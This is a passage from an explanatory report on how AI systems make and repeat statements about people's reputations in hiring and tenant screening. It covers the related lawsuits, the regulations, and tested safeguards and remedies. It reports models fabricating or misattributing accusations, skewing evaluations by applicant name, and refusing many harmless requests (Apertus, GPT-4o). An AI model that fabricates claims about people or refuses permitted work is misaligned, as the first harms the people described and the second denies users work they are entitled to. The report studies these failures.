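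An agency must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", so one with careful procedures can make a mistake without breaking the law. People can recover losses caused by careless procedures. If the violation was wilful, which includes reckless, they can claim $100 to $1,000 without proving any loss, and possibly punitive damages. They don't have to show malice, or that a reader took the statement as fact. In return, the Act blocks many defamation claims against agencies unless there was malice or intent to injure.

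The accuracy duty suits fabrications and mix-ups because an agency can check them against a record. But it is hard to imagine a procedure that would make a subjective judgment such as "team player" as accurate as possible.

### Criminal and eviction records matched by name

In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report carried a warning that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others US businesses may not deal with. He wasn't on the list. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared only first and last names.

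The lawsuit that followed, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), covered 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could seek damages in federal court for the inaccuracy. The other 6,332 couldn't, because no business had received their alerts and so the alerts hadn't harmed them. An applicant presumably couldn't seek damages in federal court for a false sentence in a file that no employer opened, either.

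Tenant screening companies have used loose matching rules too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the Act's enforcers, alleged in 2018 that RealPage had for years matched applicants to criminal records that had the same last name and only a similar first name, middle name or date of birth. RealPage paid $3 million to settle. AppFolio paid $4.25 million in 2020 over allegations that it passed on a supplier's criminal and eviction records without adequate checks. TransUnion's rental screening business paid $15 million in 2023 to settle claims that included listing one eviction case several times and reporting sealed records. Such entries could make tenants look worse than they were even when the company had identified the right person.

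These allegations come from cases the companies settled, and regulators pick cases where something has already gone wrong. The records are good evidence of how mix-ups happen, but they don't give the industry's error rate.

Even a matching program that is right about nearly everyone can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 10,000 people apply for flats and 200 of them have a criminal record. The program looks for each name in a national database and finds all 200. Of the other 9,800 applicants, 3% happen to share a name with somebody in the database, so the program flags 294 of them as well. It has treated 97% of applicants correctly, yet 294 of the 494 people it flagged, or 60%, are innocent namesakes. In general:

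innocent share of flags = (1 − p)f ÷ [(1 − p)f + ps]

Here p is the share of applicants with a record (0.02 in the example), f is the chance that someone without a record matches one anyway (0.03), and s is the share of real records the program finds (1).

The result depends heavily on how common the names are and on what else the program compares. In the table, the number of real records stays at 200, but the share of accidental matches rises to 12% for a group with common surnames. A check on year of birth is then added, which removes 39 of every 40 accidental matches. All the rates are invented for illustration.

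| Applicants and method | Innocent people flagged | All people flagged | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less common surnames, name only | 294 | 494 | 60% |
| Common surnames, name only | 1,176 | 1,376 | 85% |
| Less common surnames, name and birth year | 7 | 207 | 3% |
| Common surnames, name and birth year | 29 | 229 | 13% |

Checking birth years would rule out fewer false matches in practice, because first names go in and out of fashion and so people who share a name are often close in age. The check also requires a birth year in the record, but some courts remove dates of birth from public files to protect privacy, and eviction filings often give only a name and an address.

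The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Act's other main federal enforcer, said in a 2021 opinion that matching records to people by name alone is not a reasonable procedure. It warned that the risk of mistaken matches was greater for Hispanic, Black and Asian people, because they are more likely to share a surname with others in their group. A program that treats every name the same way can therefore harm some groups more than others. The bureau withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the accuracy duty is in the statute and still applies.

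### The SafeRent settlement

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, under which a public agency pays part of the rent to the landlord. She had a long record of paying rent on time. SafeRent, a tenant screening company, gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord reject her application, which the landlord did. SafeRent didn't explain in its report how it had calculated the score.

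Louis and others sued SafeRent under the Fair Housing Act. They argued that the score counted credit history and debts unrelated to rent but did not count the voucher, which guaranteed most of the rent. Black and Hispanic applicants use vouchers more often and have lower credit scores on average, so the score allegedly had a disparate impact on them, meaning it harmed a protected group disproportionately, whether or not anyone intended it. SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions, but in July 2023 a federal judge let the housing claim continue.

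SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, so the case did not establish that its score discriminated. The court gave the settlement final approval in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not score applicants with vouchers unless an outside fair-housing organisation has validated the scoring model. This restriction will probably matter more than the money because it affects future applicants.

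The complaint was about what the score left out, so correcting errors in Louis's file wouldn't have solved the problem. Rickman found similar omissions in model-written summaries of care notes.

### What is known of language models in tenant screening

The cases above all concern older matching and scoring software. No enforcement action or settlement is known to involve a tenant report written by a language model, and no published test measures how often such reports attach a record to the wrong tenant.

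A language model might do better than a crude matching program, because it can detect that a court document mentions a different middle name or a spouse the applicant never had. It might also write a fluent paragraph that leaves the discrepancy out. Either way, its errors would be harder to investigate. The FTC could describe RealPage's matching rule in a sentence, and anyone with the data could have worked out who was affected. A language model has no such written rule, so an investigator would have to rerun old cases, and the model might give different answers the second time.

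### Kistler v. Eightfold

The lawsuit most closely connected to language models is against Eightfold, which sells recruitment software to large employers. Erin Kistler, a product manager with about 19 years' experience, and Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager with over ten, sued the company on January 20, 2026, after applying unsuccessfully to PayPal, Microsoft and others. Bhaumik had applied for a job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later.

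The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold compiles dossiers on applicants from their applications, from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and from its own data on other applicants, and that it adds inferences about their personality and prospects. They say employers then receive a report that the applicant can't see or correct. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the complaint alleges that Eightfold labels people a "team player" or an "introvert" before any person reads the application. If the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies, those labels fall within its definition of a consumer report, because they describe personal characteristics.

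The complaint describes how the platform produces its Match Score, relying mostly on a post by an Eightfold engineer. First, a language model compares the job description with the applicant's profile, so that a machine-learning engineer at a finance start-up and a data scientist at an insurer can count as similar. The system then calculates features such as how far the applicant's skills overlap with the job's, what job title the applicant might hold next, and how closely the applicant resembles people who have done the job well. Finally, another model, trained on tens of millions of past pairings of applicants and jobs, combines these features into a prediction and gives a score from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5.

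Eightfold calls the result a "likelihood of success", but the outcomes it mentions in its marketing are interviews, offers and hires. These show whether an employer wanted someone, not whether they did the job well. A model trained on such outcomes could learn employers' past prejudices along with their good judgment. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold sold consumer reports without the disclosures and safeguards the Act requires. They don't allege discrimination, and their complaint doesn't show that Eightfold's model learned employers' prejudices.

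Eightfold denies this. It says it doesn't scrape social media and uses data that candidates share or customers provide, according to Particle.news' *Job Applicants Sue Eightfold AI Over Secret Hiring Scores, Citing Credit-Reporting Laws*. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it isn't a consumer reporting agency because it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The case is now in federal court, and no ruling on the motion is known.

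The argument about internal use is strong if the software analyses only what an applicant sent to that employer. A company that sells a spreadsheet doesn't become a reporting agency when a recruiter types applicants' details into it. The argument is much weaker if Eightfold adds information from elsewhere, because it would then be assembling a file that the employer didn't have. The parties dispute where the data came from, and a court can't settle that from the complaint alone.

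The CFPB took a similar view in its 2024 circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores, which Kistler and Bhaumik cite. The circular stated that a company could be "assembling" or "evaluating" information if it generated scores with data from public sources or from other employers. It also stated that collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm could be enough. That second theory could cover many more companies, since nearly every developer of a hiring model trains it on data about people, and a court might hesitate to call all of them reporting agencies.

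The government rescinded the bureau's circular in 2025, as Built In notes. This makes federal enforcement less likely, and the plaintiffs can no longer cite the circular as current guidance. But the definition in the Act hasn't changed, and courts were never bound to follow the circular.

An older case about LinkedIn may help Eightfold somewhat. LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" showed an employer which people in its network had once worked at the same company as an applicant (Mintz, 2015). In *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation* (2015), a federal magistrate judge dismissed a claim that these were consumer reports. LinkedIn's users had supplied their work histories in order to share them, and the searches helped employers find people to ask about an applicant but did not assess the applicant. Scoring applicants to rank them by predicted success seems closer to assessing them.

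Winning the lawsuit would give applicants a right to see what the employer saw, but it wouldn't establish that a score of 2.5 was wrong. The duty of accuracy applies most naturally to the facts used to produce a score, such as whether the applicant held a listed job.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software and was rejected every time. His lawsuit, filed in 2023, claims discrimination by race, age and disability, and three more named applicants have joined it. The court later allowed a claim of sex discrimination as well.

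Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three Workday features at issue. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. These features match and rank people, and the case doesn't depend on whether any of them uses a language model.

Workday doesn't employ the people it screens, so the first dispute was over whether they could sue it. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains the court's July 2024 ruling that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because its tools allegedly rejected some candidates and recommended others, as employers traditionally do themselves. By contrast, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker plays no part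 in the decision. In May 2025 the court let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective of applicants aged 40 and over, excluding those whom an employer had screened only on the employer's own criteria.

That distinction will be hard to apply to a language model. In a set-up like Karvonen and Marks's, the employer would supply the careers page and the selection rule, and a vendor would supply the model, but the large racial gaps appeared only when these were combined.

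In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed disparate impact claims against Workday to proceed, according to Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). Whether job applicants can bring such claims under federal age discrimination law is contested, and two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

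The ruling of June 22, 2026 concerned California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that Lin let the claims under it continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday could be directly liable for its own conduct there, even if the applicant and the job were in another state. She also accepted a disability claim based on proxies, such as a gap for medical leave that a tool might count against an applicant. Pratt's two years of caring for her father would look similar on a résumé. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory about Workday's treatment of its own job applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't had permission to add either.

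None of these rulings finds that the software discriminates, and the plaintiffs have had trouble getting evidence that could show it. According to Strydom, the court refused to make Workday hand over applicant data owned by the employers that use its software. It also held that Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match were privileged, because lawyers had directed them in order to give legal advice. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed class certification and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argued that for the overwhelming majority of them, there was no evidence that its AI had scored them. Bot Mutiny reports that the plaintiffs' expert hadn't analysed age, because the data they obtained didn't include it.

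Workday also pointed out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People generally join such a lawsuit because employers turned them down, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the features had an effect. A useful comparison would need the success rates of older and younger applicants at both groups of employers, the kind of data the plaintiffs couldn't get. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

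The experiments on applicant screening mostly varied names to suggest race and gender, so they also don't show how current models treat a 55-year-old applicant.

### The federal position on disparate impact

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. An executive order in April 2025 required them to give such cases low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which had supported Mobley earlier in his case, moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC had also deleted its guidance on assessing whether hiring software has a disparate impact. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the Justice Department went further in a memo of June 9, 2026, arguing that the EEOC's guidelines conflict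 with Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination.

Private plaintiffs like Mobley and Louis can still sue over disparate impact, because a memo can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it too. Attorneys general from 14 states responded in September with joint guidance that the doctrine remains enforceable under state and federal law. But applicants now have to find their own lawyers and experts, without a federal agency that could demand an employer's records.

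Even vigorous enforcement would miss arbitrary treatment that averages out between groups, because a disparate impact claim compares how groups fare.

### State and city rules

States and cities have made the strongest recent US rules on applicant scores. These rules differ in whether they would cover a language model that writes a paragraph about an applicant when a recruiter does the scoring and makes the decision.

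| Place | Position in December 2026 | Main requirements | Covers a prose summary without a score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | In force since July 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit, published results, 10 business days' notice to candidates | Doubtful |
| California | Employment rules in force since October 2025; privacy rules apply from January 1, 2027 | No discrimination through automated systems; employers keep records for four years | Yes, under the employment rules |
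| Illinois | In force since January 1, 2026 | No discriminatory use of AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions; notice of its use | Yes |
| Colorado | New law applies from January 1, 2027 | Notice, and an explanation after an adverse decision | Probably, if it materially influences the decision |

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assist or replace a person's judgment. A paragraph that calls someone "pleasant" arguably isn't simplified output. The law requires an audit that compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity.

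The city hardly enforced the law at first. Its regulator reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while a state audit in December 2025 found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Mills reports that the regulator has investigated proactively since January 2026 and has issued its first real fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

California's employment rules apply to any computational process that makes or "facilitates" a decision about a job applicant or employee, which is broad enough to include a model's summary of that person. Littler's *California Courts Cannot Second-Guess the Outcome of an Employer's Individualized Assessment* explains that a separate state law, the Fair Chance Act, requires employers to take several steps before they rely on a criminal record. The privacy rules that apply from January cover housing as well as jobs, but only where the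 technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They probably would not cover a landlord who reads a model's summary and then decides.

Illinois has the clearest coverage because its definition of AI expressly includes generative AI. The state also bars employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group.

Colorado's position has changed the most. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the act, then replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The new law is narrower, concentrates on notice and explanation, and covers both housing and employment. Until it takes effect in January, applicants in Colorado have only the general laws on discrimination and consumer reports.

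### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its obligations to a list of "high-risk" uses. In employment, the list includes systems intended to filter applications, evaluate candidates, decide on promotion or dismissal, and monitor or assess staff performance. It also includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or decide on admission to schools and universities. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, and design for accuracy and human oversight. Employers that use the systems also have duties, including telling staff and applicants about their use.

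Some systems on the list can avoid the high-risk label if they do only a narrow or preparatory task, and a vendor might claim this for a tool that only summarises CVs. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. A summary that describes how well an applicant suits a job would almost certainly count as profiling.

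These obligations aren't in force yet. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. A few bans have applied since February 2025, including one on scoring people by their social behaviour or personality if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. European data-protection law also applies already.

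Tenant screening has no entry of its own on the list. A tool that predicts whether an applicant can pay the rent may qualify as a creditworthiness check, but one that summarises former landlords' opinions of the applicant probably doesn't. Whether a system is high-risk also depends on its intended use. An AI search summary is intended for general use, so a recruiter typing in a name doesn't make it high-risk.

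## Tests of safeguards before a statement is used

The EU's AI Act will eventually require hiring software to be designed for accuracy and human oversight, but it doesn't establish which safeguards work. Researchers have tested several that a developer or employer could apply before anyone acts on a model's judgment of someone's reputation. Most help with one of the three failures (fabrication, mix-ups and shifted wording) and do little about the others.

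### Training models to say "I don't know"

In the later stages of training, a developer can reward a model for declining to answer when it lacks the facts. Training at this stage generally reduces how often a model makes things up, but Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which a model trained on facts new to it made things up less often at first and more often later. A vendor that trains a model on its clients' personnel files could have the same problem.

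The closest thing to a test on private people is the test of Apertus, a model that mostly refused to write about them but also refused many requests that only sounded risky. An employer can tolerate some refusals, but they may hurt the applicant if a recruiter takes "no information found" as a bad sign.

A careless instruction can undo the training. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had five models write German résumés from job-matching profiles and told them to make realistic assumptions wherever a profile lacked a detail. That was harmless in an experiment on gender and ethnicity, but in a real hiring system it would tell the model to invent facts, such as Joanne Pratt's supply-teaching job. Telling the model to leave unknown fields blank takes almost no effort.

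Abstention doesn't prevent mix-ups, because a model can be confident about the wrong Joanne Pratt. It has no bearing on evaluative wording.

### Checking each claim against a source

Another way to catch fabrications is to require a source for every claim and have a second program check that the source supports it. Nghiem and colleagues did this with MiniCheck, a program that estimated the probability that a résumé supported each factual sentence in a summary. They examined 50 sentences that had scored below 0.6. One researcher judged that 40 were fair paraphrases, seven added a favourable or unfavourable gloss, and only three made a claim the résumé didn't support. Two language models labelled the same sentences, and one found four unsupported claims while the other found one.

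A recruiter who followed up every flag would therefore spend most of the time checking false alarms. The audit covered only flagged sentences, so it doesn't show how many fabrications the checker missed. The scores also varied with the applicant's name. For the third sentence of GPT-4o-mini's summaries, the gap between the highest and lowest scores across eight names averaged 0.30. With a fixed cut-off, the checker could flag a sentence under one name and pass the equivalent sentence under another.

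A source can support a claim but be about a different person with the same name. To catch a mix-up, the software has to match something besides the name, such as a date of birth, an employer or a licence number, and withhold the claim if nothing matches. MiniCheck's results don't show how well this would work, because each summary came from one person's résumé. The software will also withhold some true claims, since newspapers seldom print dates of birth. If the withheld claim is that a teacher lost her licence, a school can't ignore it, so someone would have to look up the licence number in the official register.

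### Removing names

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tests name removal directly. The researchers put 12 men's and 12 women's names on 60 Japanese-format résumés and asked five models to score them from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender made no significant difference, but a filter that replaced the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap.

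The filter, which replaced names with a placeholder, was almost certain to work because the men's and women's résumés differed only in the name. More surprisingly, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, and the researchers had to leave that model out of the analysis.

Real résumés contain clues to gender besides the name. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, the name, title and pronouns accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gender gap in the cases where their effect was detectable. The rest came from descriptions such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which a name filter would not remove.

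Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested résumés without names. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. The tested models could identify both gender and ethnicity with high accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone. Identifying gender took several clues, and the model's accuracy rose as the researchers added activities, then volunteering, then hobbies. People who saw all the clues were also almost always right, so removing names doesn't hide gender or ethnicity from human readers either.

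Across 18 models, résumés with added details associated with Chinese men ranked highest on average, while those with details associated with Malay and Indian women tended to rank near the bottom. When the models compared each version with a plain résumé, the gap in success rates between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. The gap averaged 7.2 points when the models were asked for a short explanation first, but the effect varied between models and could be due to chance.

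Membership of a robotics club might be a real qualification, but Tan and colleagues report that the Chinese-associated résumé still won most often in all four models they tested when the versions differed only in the stated language, which no job required. They deliberately chose stereotyped details, so the effect on ordinary résumés is probably smaller. Deleting such details would hurt some applicants, since a school may want a teacher who speaks Tamil. If the model's developer applied it, the internal correction that Karvonen and Marks tested could reduce the effect of these details without deleting them.

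Leininger and colleagues removed the names only after the models had written the German résumés, and also replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple classifier could still reliably tell which résumés the models had written for men and which for women, because the models had chosen slightly different neutral words. Ethnicity was much harder to recover. An employer should therefore remove the name before the first model reads the file, but cannot do this for a letter that a referee has already used a model to draft.

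Removing names helps with shifted wording but not with fabrication, and it can make mix-ups harder to catch if the person checking the file no longer knows whose it is.

### Separating facts from evaluation

Changing an applicant's name mostly affected the evaluative sentence, so Nghiem and colleagues recommend having the model extract facts in one step and evaluate the applicant in another. They did not test a summary containing only facts, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. Differences in how agentic and how opinionated the evaluative sentence was explained only 9% to 17% of the variation in the gap between two names' scores.

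Choosing which facts to include is also a kind of evaluation. Gemma's summaries of care notes, for example, named a man's illnesses but called a woman's "health complications". Using the same list of fields for every applicant would limit this. The recruiter would then have to evaluate the facts, which takes longer and may introduce the recruiter's own biases.

### Running the model again

An employer can also run the model more than once on the same file to check whether its judgment changes. Nghiem and colleagues had each model write every summary twice under each of eight names, using settings meant to give the same text both times, though small differences in how computers process a request can still change the output. They scored the evaluative sentence for agency and for subjectivity, or how opinionated it was. They counted a difference as large if it was bigger than 95% of the differences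 between two runs with the same name.

Across 57,808 sets of eight versions, changing the name produced at least one large difference in 22% to 29% of sets, depending on the model and the measure. Of those unstable sets, 72% to 88% also had a large difference between two runs with the same name, compared with 18% to 21% of all sets. This check does not require knowing an applicant's race or gender.

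Repetition rarely gave false alarms, since almost every set it flagged was also sensitive to a change of name. For agency in GPT-4o-mini's summaries, 29% of sets were unstable under a change of name, and 72% of those were also unstable under repetition. Sets unstable under both therefore made up 21% of all sets (0.29 × 0.72), which equals the total share that were unstable under repetition. The figures for the other models give the same result.

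Even if every flag were right, a single repeat would catch only 17% to 23% of the unstable cases, not the roughly three quarters of high-risk cases that Nghiem and colleagues suggest. A real applicant has one name, and by definition two runs under one name differ greatly only about 5% of the time. The 72% to 88% range comes from repeating all eight versions, which takes 16 runs. An employer could do better than a single repeat by running the file once under each of eight invented names and comparing the results, which still doesn't require knowing the applicant's group.

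Repetition is still necessary when the name is removed. In the Japanese experiment, pairs of identical résumés without names received different scores 17% of the time.

Repeating a prompt can also expose fabrications that change from run to run, like the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. It won't catch a mix-up or a bias that appears every time.

### Human review

Employers and vendors often promise that a person will check the model's work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* argues that this promise means little unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

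In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people correct a biased recommendation or copy it. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 participants recruited from an online panel. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two résumés belonged to White men and two to men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four applicants were about equally qualified. The fifth applicant was unqualified and was included to catch inattentive participants. The first round had no AI advice, while later rounds had simulated AI recommendations, some neutral and some favouring one group moderately or completely.

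The table shows the results for well-paid, high-status jobs.

| Simulated AI advice | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often participants chose more White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Always favours White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Always favours the other group | 0% | 9% |

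When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices were biased to almost exactly the same degree. When it was totally biased, their choices were only slightly less so. For low-status jobs, they followed totally biased advice about 85% of the time. Even participants who called the advice poor could be swayed by it. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand appeared to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13 percentage points, but no single comparison was statistically significant.

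The experiment probably overstates how readily a careful recruiter would follow bad advice. The four main applicants were equally good, so following the AI never meant rejecting a better one, and using its advice as a tie-breaker was reasonable. The bias was also hard to spot, because each participant saw each kind of advice only once. But reviewers at work have the same difficulty, because someone who sees only one shortlist, or one applicant described as "pleasant", has no pattern to notice.

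Professional recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal that employs Kaya. Jobindex's software suggests 100 candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters can use the list or ignore it. They don't see names or photos in the search results. Kaya and Bogers divided women's rate of selection by men's, so 1 means equal rates. For vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the software's top suggestions, 0.79 among the people recruiters contacted from the list, and 0.88 among those they found in their own searches afterwards.

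Review therefore narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The ratio compares selected candidates with everyone in the database, not just those suited to the job, so a figure below 1 isn't proof of bias. Recruiters also chose when to use the list, so comparing those vacancies with the rest is risky. The software only matched CVs to vacancies, so the study doesn't show how recruiters respond to a model's prose. Still, the recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy and could look beyond the software's suggestions, while the Washington participants had five résumés and four minutes, which may explain much of the contrast between the two studies.

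Overruling recommendations more often doesn't always lead to better decisions. "From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents" cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who appeared to make more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires on average. Better software can also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI.

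A reviewer with the original documents can catch fabrications and some mix-ups, but only in files that someone opens. The person reading the list that included Pratt stopped at the twentieth entry and did not reach Pratt, who was sixty-first.

### Pratt's summary, rewritten

Pratt's original summary mentioned solid experience, difficulty with classroom management and "possible concerns about past conduct", and rated her professionalism 2 out of 5. Suppose the school district now looks up her licence number in the state register, removes her name, and has the model fill in fixed fields, with a source for each. The model must leave unknown fields blank and may not evaluate her. The district runs the model several times and marks any entry that changes between runs. The studies tested these measures separately, if at all, so their combined effect is unknown.

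| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching experience | Nine years, primary | Résumé |
| Two years without listed work | No information | – |
| Reading scheme | Sources disagree: "founded" or "helped to run" | Reference letter; résumé |
| Classroom management | Applicant discussed this; listen to the answer | Interview recording, at 4 minutes 12 seconds |
| Teaching licence | Valid, never revoked | State register, matched by licence number |
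| Overall assessment | For the recruiter to complete | – |

The recording restores the "never" that the transcript lost, and the newspaper story about the other Joanne Pratt no longer appears. The recruiter can ask about the reading scheme instead of trusting the letter. But the new summary has no score to sort by, so the district must either pay someone to read every file or find another fair way to shorten the list.

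## Correction and appeal after a statement is made

Joanne Pratt couldn't contest her original summary because nobody told her it existed. To challenge a reputational judgment, a subject has to find out about it, see the wording, learn where the claims came from, get them corrected, and persuade whoever relied on them to reconsider. Missing one step can make the rest useless, since a corrected file doesn't help an applicant if the employer has already hired someone else.

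Language models make each step harder. Their answers vary, so Pratt could look herself up, find nothing wrong, and still lose a job because of what a recruiter saw. The answer may cite no source, or one that doesn't contain the claim. A model contains no file on Pratt that an employee could open and amend, so finding out what it associates with her takes testing. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) reports such tests on 15 models, in which larger models had memorised more about people, especially people with a bigger presence on the web. By the time a developer fixes the model, someone may have copied the false text into an email, a personnel file or a web page that another model later retrieves.

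### Blocking a name

The quickest remedy is a filter outside the model that blocks any answer containing the subject's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer". 404 Media reported that typing the name anywhere in a prompt produced an error and ended the chat, and that asking ChatGPT to read the name backwards did not prevent the error. The names of Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, both of whom ChatGPT had falsely accused, had the same effect.

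It was unclear which David Mayer the filter concerned. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests it was a theatre historian who had been confused on terrorist watch lists with a Chechen member of Islamic State. OpenAI said a glitch had wrongly flagged the name, according to Particle.news' *ChatGPT's 'David Mayer' Glitch Resolved, But Broader Questions Persist*. OpenAI soon lifted that block, but TechSpot listed five names that still stopped the chatbot, including Hood's and Turley's.

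Futurism describes a user who changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer and found that the program wouldn't acknowledge it. A job applicant who shares Jonathan Turley's name could fare worse, because a recruiter who pastes his CV into ChatGPT and gets an error might move on to the next applicant.

The filter also didn't reach some of the readers who matter most. It affected only the ChatGPT apps, not the API that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models (Willison, 2024). A hiring tool built on the API could have repeated the accusation against Turley while ordinary ChatGPT users saw an error message. A block is a reasonable stopgap for a grave accusation only if it covers every product that uses the model.

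### Correcting the source page

If an AI search summary repeats a false claim from a web page, correcting the page can help, because the model bases later summaries on the new version. Google also offers a menu beside each ordinary search result. According to MacRumors' *Google Makes It Easier to Remove Personal Info From Search Results* (2025), people can use it to ask Google to refresh an outdated result, remove details such as a home address, or review a result on legal grounds.

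This is little use against a fabrication, which has no source page, or a mix-up, since the newspaper that reported the other Joanne Pratt's lost licence has nothing to correct. Pratt could publish a page giving her town and explaining that she is a different teacher, which a search-based model could use to tell the two women apart. No known published test shows how well this works, and it could backfire, as Turley's denial did when Bing cited it as a source for the accusation. A model that answers without searching won't reflect the new page until its developer trains it again.

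### Editing facts inside a model

Researchers have tried to correct individual facts by changing a small part of a model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets. The usual method starts by finding the layer where the last token of a name most strongly determines the answer. Let k be the list of numbers representing the name as it enters that layer, and m the list that would lead to the desired answer. The researchers then look for the change Δ to the layer's weights W that makes this distance as small as possible:

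‖(W + Δ)k − m‖

A second term in the calculation discourages changes to other facts, but it can't protect a namesake. A model processes text from left to right, so if a sentence begins with "Joanne Pratt", k is the same whichever woman the user means, and the edit affects both.

Early tests of model editing reported success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that six methods averaged only 38.5% on realistic questions that Llama 2 had previously got wrong. One question was whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer was Horacio Coppola. The older tests gave the model "Horacio" before it produced the next word, even if it had begun with the wrong first name. They also cut off the answer at the length of the correct one, which hid anything false that came afterwards. With some editing methods, the model gave the right answer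 and then added errors, which would be a poor correction for someone falsely accused of a crime.

Rewording the question had a smaller effect than these flaws in the tests. Across three models, average success on the realistic questions fell from 38.9% with the original wording to 35.1% with a paraphrase. Making many edits in succession lowered success much more, to about 10% after 1,000 edits.

Model editing is especially bad at denials. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used nine methods to teach models statements of the form "X is not Y". When they gave Llama 3 the words "X is", it answered "Y" between 34% and 92% of the time, depending on the method and the set of facts. An attempt to teach a model that someone is not a murderer could therefore strengthen the link between the name and the crime. Part of the problem may be that small models handle "not"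 poorly even without editing. Replacing the falsehood with a positive fact avoids the negation, but for most private people there is no such fact to insert, and the right answer is "I don't know".

Editing can also damage the rest of the model. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that two common methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, substantially reduced performance on mathematics, sentiment and logical inference after thousands of simultaneous edits. The paper's own method preserved nearly all of these abilities after 10,000 edits. In *FisherEdit* (2026), AlphaEdit and another existing method lowered scores on coding and science, while the new method kept them stable. With the new method, perplexity, a measure of the model's error in predicting ordinary text, rose by less than 3% between 200 and 1,000 edits. Both papers tested their own methods, but their results suggest that general damage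 is a solvable problem. It is less clear whether anyone has found a way to make the correction itself hold.

### Unlearning facts about a person

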